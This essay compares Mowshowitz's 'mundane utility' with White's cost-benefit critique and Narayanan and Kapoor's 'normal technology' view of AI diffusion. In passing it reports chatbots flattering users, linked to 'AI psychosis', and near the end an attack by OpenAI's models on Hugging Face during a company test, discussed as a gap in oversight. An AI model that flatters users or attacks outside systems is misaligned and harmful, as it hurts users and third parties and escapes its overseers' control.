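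Many everyday uses would lose little from slower AI development. The blog post *When will language models be good enough?* points out that nobody needs a model that can settle research-level conjectures to get a taco recipe. By many reports, some recent models that run on modest home computers are also approaching the best closed models of late 2025 as coding agents. Medicine and science would probably lose more, because harder problems are more likely to need more capable models. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, claims that slower AI is smoother and therefore faster. That could be true if slowing down prevented an accident that would otherwise halt the whole field.

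Mowshowitz's position on how far to slow down falls between those of Amodei, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal, and thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. In August, Mowshowitz was not yet ready to say a company should stop on its own, though he was far less confident of this than two weeks before. He was most interested in requiring safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe.

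Mowshowitz's reply to Amodei's second essay, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), was harsher about the companies. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will draw competitors into a "race to the top". Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is also racing to superintelligence. He agrees with Amodei, though, that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

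### Harms that have already arrived

People who study or litigate AI's present harms might object that "mundane" makes those harms sound minor. No critic seems to have made this complaint about the word, but some have made related ones. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for plaintiffs in copyright cases against AI companies, objects to the attention that science-fiction disasters receive. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) argues that such scenarios mostly express fear and don't point to realistic policy changes. His argument applies better to newspaper columns than to Mowshowitz, who supports specific restrictions on training.

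Present harms have also been hard to foresee. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, most observers were surprised by AI companions and by "AI psychosis", one of the harms linked to chatbots that flatter their users. AI manipulation of elections, which many people thought imminent, has not materialised. Mowshowitz writes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, "leaving the economic and social impacts". Those impacts cover a great deal, including most of what the guide describes as unpredictable.

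The label "mundane" can also affect what he is willing to trade away. The same December post discusses preemption, where federal law stops states from making their own rules. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states must stay free to go further on frontier AI, but he sees more room for preemption on "mundane utility and ordinary regulatory questions", such as content labelling, deepfakes and child safety. The practical case for this is that companies would struggle to follow fifty different labelling rules, and he would keep the right to sue them for harm. But he had called deepfakes manageable because society could try one remedy after another, and preemption would stop states from trying their own.

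## Who else uses the phrase, and how do others draw a similar line?

Hardly anyone besides Mowshowitz seems to call AI's everyday value "mundane utility". The one clear example is from Nathan Labenz, host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, who began an August 2026 interview with Mowshowitz with a "mundane utility check". Labenz used the phrase in Mowshowitz's sense, to ask how AI was helping Mowshowitz keep up with the news. He also used it in his introduction without explaining it, so he presumably expected regular listeners to understand it. But Mowshowitz is one of the show's most frequent guests, so Labenz's use is only slight evidence that the phrase has spread more widely. No example of anyone using the phrase in a changed sense has turned up.

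The answers Labenz got suggest that AI can provide mundane utility without saving time. Mowshowitz now has a model check his finished posts for typos, factual errors and weak arguments. This improves the posts but adds about half an hour to each, and he had recently skipped the check on a post that couldn't wait. Labenz uses AI to make a song for every episode and sometimes gets bogged down in failed versions. Mowshowitz pointed out that hiring an artist would take far longer, but Labenz would never have hired one.

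### The same idea in other words

Other writers have described AI's everyday value without using the phrase. In July 2024 the data scientist Chris Albon called the value of consumer AI "less some grand thing around AI agents" and more a matter of saving people an hour on some random task, millions of times a day (quoted in Willison, 2024). He was giving an impression, not a measurement, but small savings can add up. A million hours a day is roughly the working time of 180,000 full-time employees.

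That October, Drew Breunig sorted AI uses into gods, interns and cogs. In Willison's summary, *The 3 AI Use Cases*, gods replace people and work autonomously, interns do work that a person then reviews, and cogs are small, reliable parts of an automated process, such as transcription. Willison regarded the gods as science fiction and got most of his value from interns. Breunig's scheme depends on how closely people supervise the AI, while Mowshowitz cares more about what is at stake. The two don't always match. If two people at Cisco oversee the rewriting of nearly all its old software, they can hardly check every line, but the purpose is still ordinary.

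Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, is closer to Mowshowitz on the danger. He expects language models to be "very useful tools" by the 2030s, and nothing more. But he thinks someone will eventually find a different approach to AI, perhaps only a slight change to existing designs, and that by default everyone will then die within a year. Ruthenis therefore sees little cause for alarm in a better language model, because he expects the usefulness and the danger to come from different systems. Mowshowitz sees both in successive versions of the same systems.

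His forecast has aged badly. He wrote that software agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough, and he doubted that longer chains of reasoning would let AI solve mathematics. He added that if mathematics were solved, his other predictions might fail too. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should have made him revisit those predictions, even though it doesn't mean that AI has solved all of mathematics.

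### Useful, but not worth the cost

Molly White, a writer best known for criticising cryptocurrency, also used the word "mundane" but reached a very different conclusion from Mowshowitz. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (April 2024), she described language models as "kind of useful, mostly in mundane ways". She shows no sign of having taken the word from Mowshowitz. White had cited Simon Willison's experiments as evidence that the tools could be useful, and Willison (2024) quoted her sentence on his blog.

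White had tested the tools herself. When she asked Claude to proofread a newsletter, it listed eight problems, of which four were real mistakes and a fifth was an error in something she was quoting. She noted that older proofreading software could do the job without inventing errors. She was more impressed with the tools' coding. ChatGPT wrote a script to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, and it worked once she added her file's location. But while she was building a browser extension, GitHub's Copilot kept suggesting plausible code that didn't work, and she turned it off. She compared the tools to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern.

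She weighed these benefits against the electricity and water the models consume, the badly paid workers who label data and filter disturbing material, and the use of people's writing without their consent. She also counted lost jobs, disinformation, sexual abuse and workplace surveillance among the harms. She wondered whether she should pay a person to proofread her newsletters, though she had never intended to hire one. It is hard to say that an AI took work nobody was going to pay for, and the same difficulty arises with Labenz's songs.

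White drew two conclusions, and one has held up better than the other. Her commercial conclusion was that nobody could build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on a technology that brought perhaps small productivity gains, and only to people who understood its limits. That now looks wrong. She thought Copilot would never "architect a project for you", but companies now plan to have AI rewrite most of their software. Anthropic has also had two profitable quarters in a row.

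White's moral conclusion, that the benefits did not justify the exploitation and environmental damage, is harder to dismiss. Better models increase the benefits, but the people who benefit are usually not the ones who were underpaid to label the data. However, she gave no figures to support her statement that the benefits "pale in comparison to the costs". On energy, White compared AI with a web search or a spellcheck, which use much less. Tomlinson and colleagues compared it with a human writer and found that AI emitted far less carbon per page. Both comparisons could be right, because the answer depends on what the AI replaces.

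White and Mowshowitz both think critics should admit that AI is useful. White's reason is that people who have benefited from AI will stop listening to critics who deny that it is useful. She weighs its usefulness against the harm AI already does, so a sufficiently useful model could in principle change her conclusion, at least if the companies also treated people better. But greater usefulness would not remove Mowshowitz's reason for restricting frontier training.

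### What "normal" technology means

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They reject the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

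They base the slow timetable on the steps between a new technique and its effects. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption spreads, and it may require companies to reorganise or governments to change the law. In an example from a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use that tool en masse is diffusion.

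Each step can take a long time. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they rearranged their factories around production lines. Safety concerns add further delay in medicine. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly relying on doctors' own suspicion of infection.

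Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but did so for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The resulting rise in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Roughly,

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx h \times g$$

where $h$ is the share of working hours in which people use AI and $g$ is the gain during those hours. The survey's figures imply that $g$ was about 25 per cent. A better model raises $g$, but the total stays small until $h$ rises too, and that depends on people changing how they work. The numbers are more than two years old and $h$ is surely higher now. Mowshowitz's own examples of firms with no coding agents, or with works councils that supposedly forbid AI, still fit the pattern.

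The evidence that AI spreads slowly is less reassuring about AI research itself. Hospitals have to protect patients and factories have to rearrange buildings before they can use AI widely, but an AI company can give its latest model to its own programmers the day it is ready. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, acknowledged that the need to adapt was reaching their field first. If AI speeds up AI research before it changes hospitals or courts, slow adoption in those sectors will not have delayed the process that Mowshowitz most fears.

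"Normal" has caused confusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor have had to explain that it doesn't mean "mundane or predictable". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, says that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have signalled their disagreement with people who treat AI as exceptional. Narayanan told his audience in Seoul that he did not mean a hammer or a toothbrush, and compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution. Their "normal" therefore covers much more than Mowshowitz's "mundane", including a technology that remakes the economy over 40 years, which Mowshowitz would hardly call mundane.

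Some readers still find the word "normal" misleading. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum took an interview with Narayanan to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, and thought this sounded close to AGI. A commenter replied that a collection of narrow systems might be enough to make those decisions. The objection to the title is fair, but it doesn't affect the claim about slow diffusion.

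### The condition about self-improvement

The authors' position on recursive self-improvement has shifted. In the 2025 guide they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the technology. They did not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, and thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it. In July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as one possible cause.

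This is a substantial concession, because what he had treated as compatible with the framework had become a possible reason to abandon it. Still, he said he wasn't losing much sleep over self-improvement and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had already named self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. The authors had replied that it wasn't central for them, but by mid-2026 it was at least close to being so.

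Mowshowitz does not seem to have replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor, or to White. He came closest in an early 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!*, where he criticised people who want AI to be "only internet big". He thought steadily increasing self-improvement had already begun, so in his view the exception Narayanan later allowed for was partly under way. He also argued that even if models never improved again, and "it's just a diffusion story from here", the effect on jobs would be very large.

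Mowshowitz guessed that AI was already adding between half a percentage point and one point to American economic growth. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey with a similar range, though for a rise in the level of productivity, not for yearly growth. They differ more from Mowshowitz about what happens once AI automates today's jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI doesn't yet do, including some that may not exist today. Mowshowitz expects AI to take the new tasks as well, so quickly that the transition never ends.

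He also said that people "desperately want to tell themselves a story" in which it still makes sense to save for retirement. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, similarly attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. Such motives do very little to show who is right. When Ruthenis accused believers in language models of desperately wanting them to be a bigger deal than they are, a commenter replied that far more people want the opposite.

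### One tool, three conclusions

One of White's examples shows how these views differ. Someone she knows made a custom model from their own emails and used it to draft fairly standard documents that used to take hours. Suppose it saves the person four hours in a 40-hour week.

Mowshowitz could recommend the tool to his readers and leave its use unrestricted, while inferring nothing reassuring about the next frontier model.

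White accepts that the tool is useful to her acquaintance, but she asks more broadly whether people want to do such work at all. If a company requires reports that nobody reads, it could save the same four hours by cancelling them. If the reports are necessary, she would still ask who bore the burden of that convenience, including the people whose work went into the training data.

Narayanan and Kapoor would count one person's success with the tool as adoption, which tells them little about the whole firm. Four hours is 10 per cent of a 40-hour week, but if only one employee in twenty saves that much, the firm saves 0.5 per cent of its working time. Larger gains would require the other employees to learn the tool and managers to change who checks and signs the documents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan recommends that governments promote diffusion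 and improve resilience, meaning institutions' ability to cope with harm. He and Kapoor would pay most attention to how people use the tool, because they think both benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment.

They therefore disagree with Mowshowitz about where to intervene. They warn that drastic measures to stop superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal, for instance by deepening inequality. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face is a difficulty for them because it happened during a company test, before any customer was involved. They could answer that a test with internet access is already a kind of deployment, and that OpenAI should have controlled it like one. But a government that accepted this answer would have to inspect what happens inside AI companies before release, which is much of what Mowshowitz wants.
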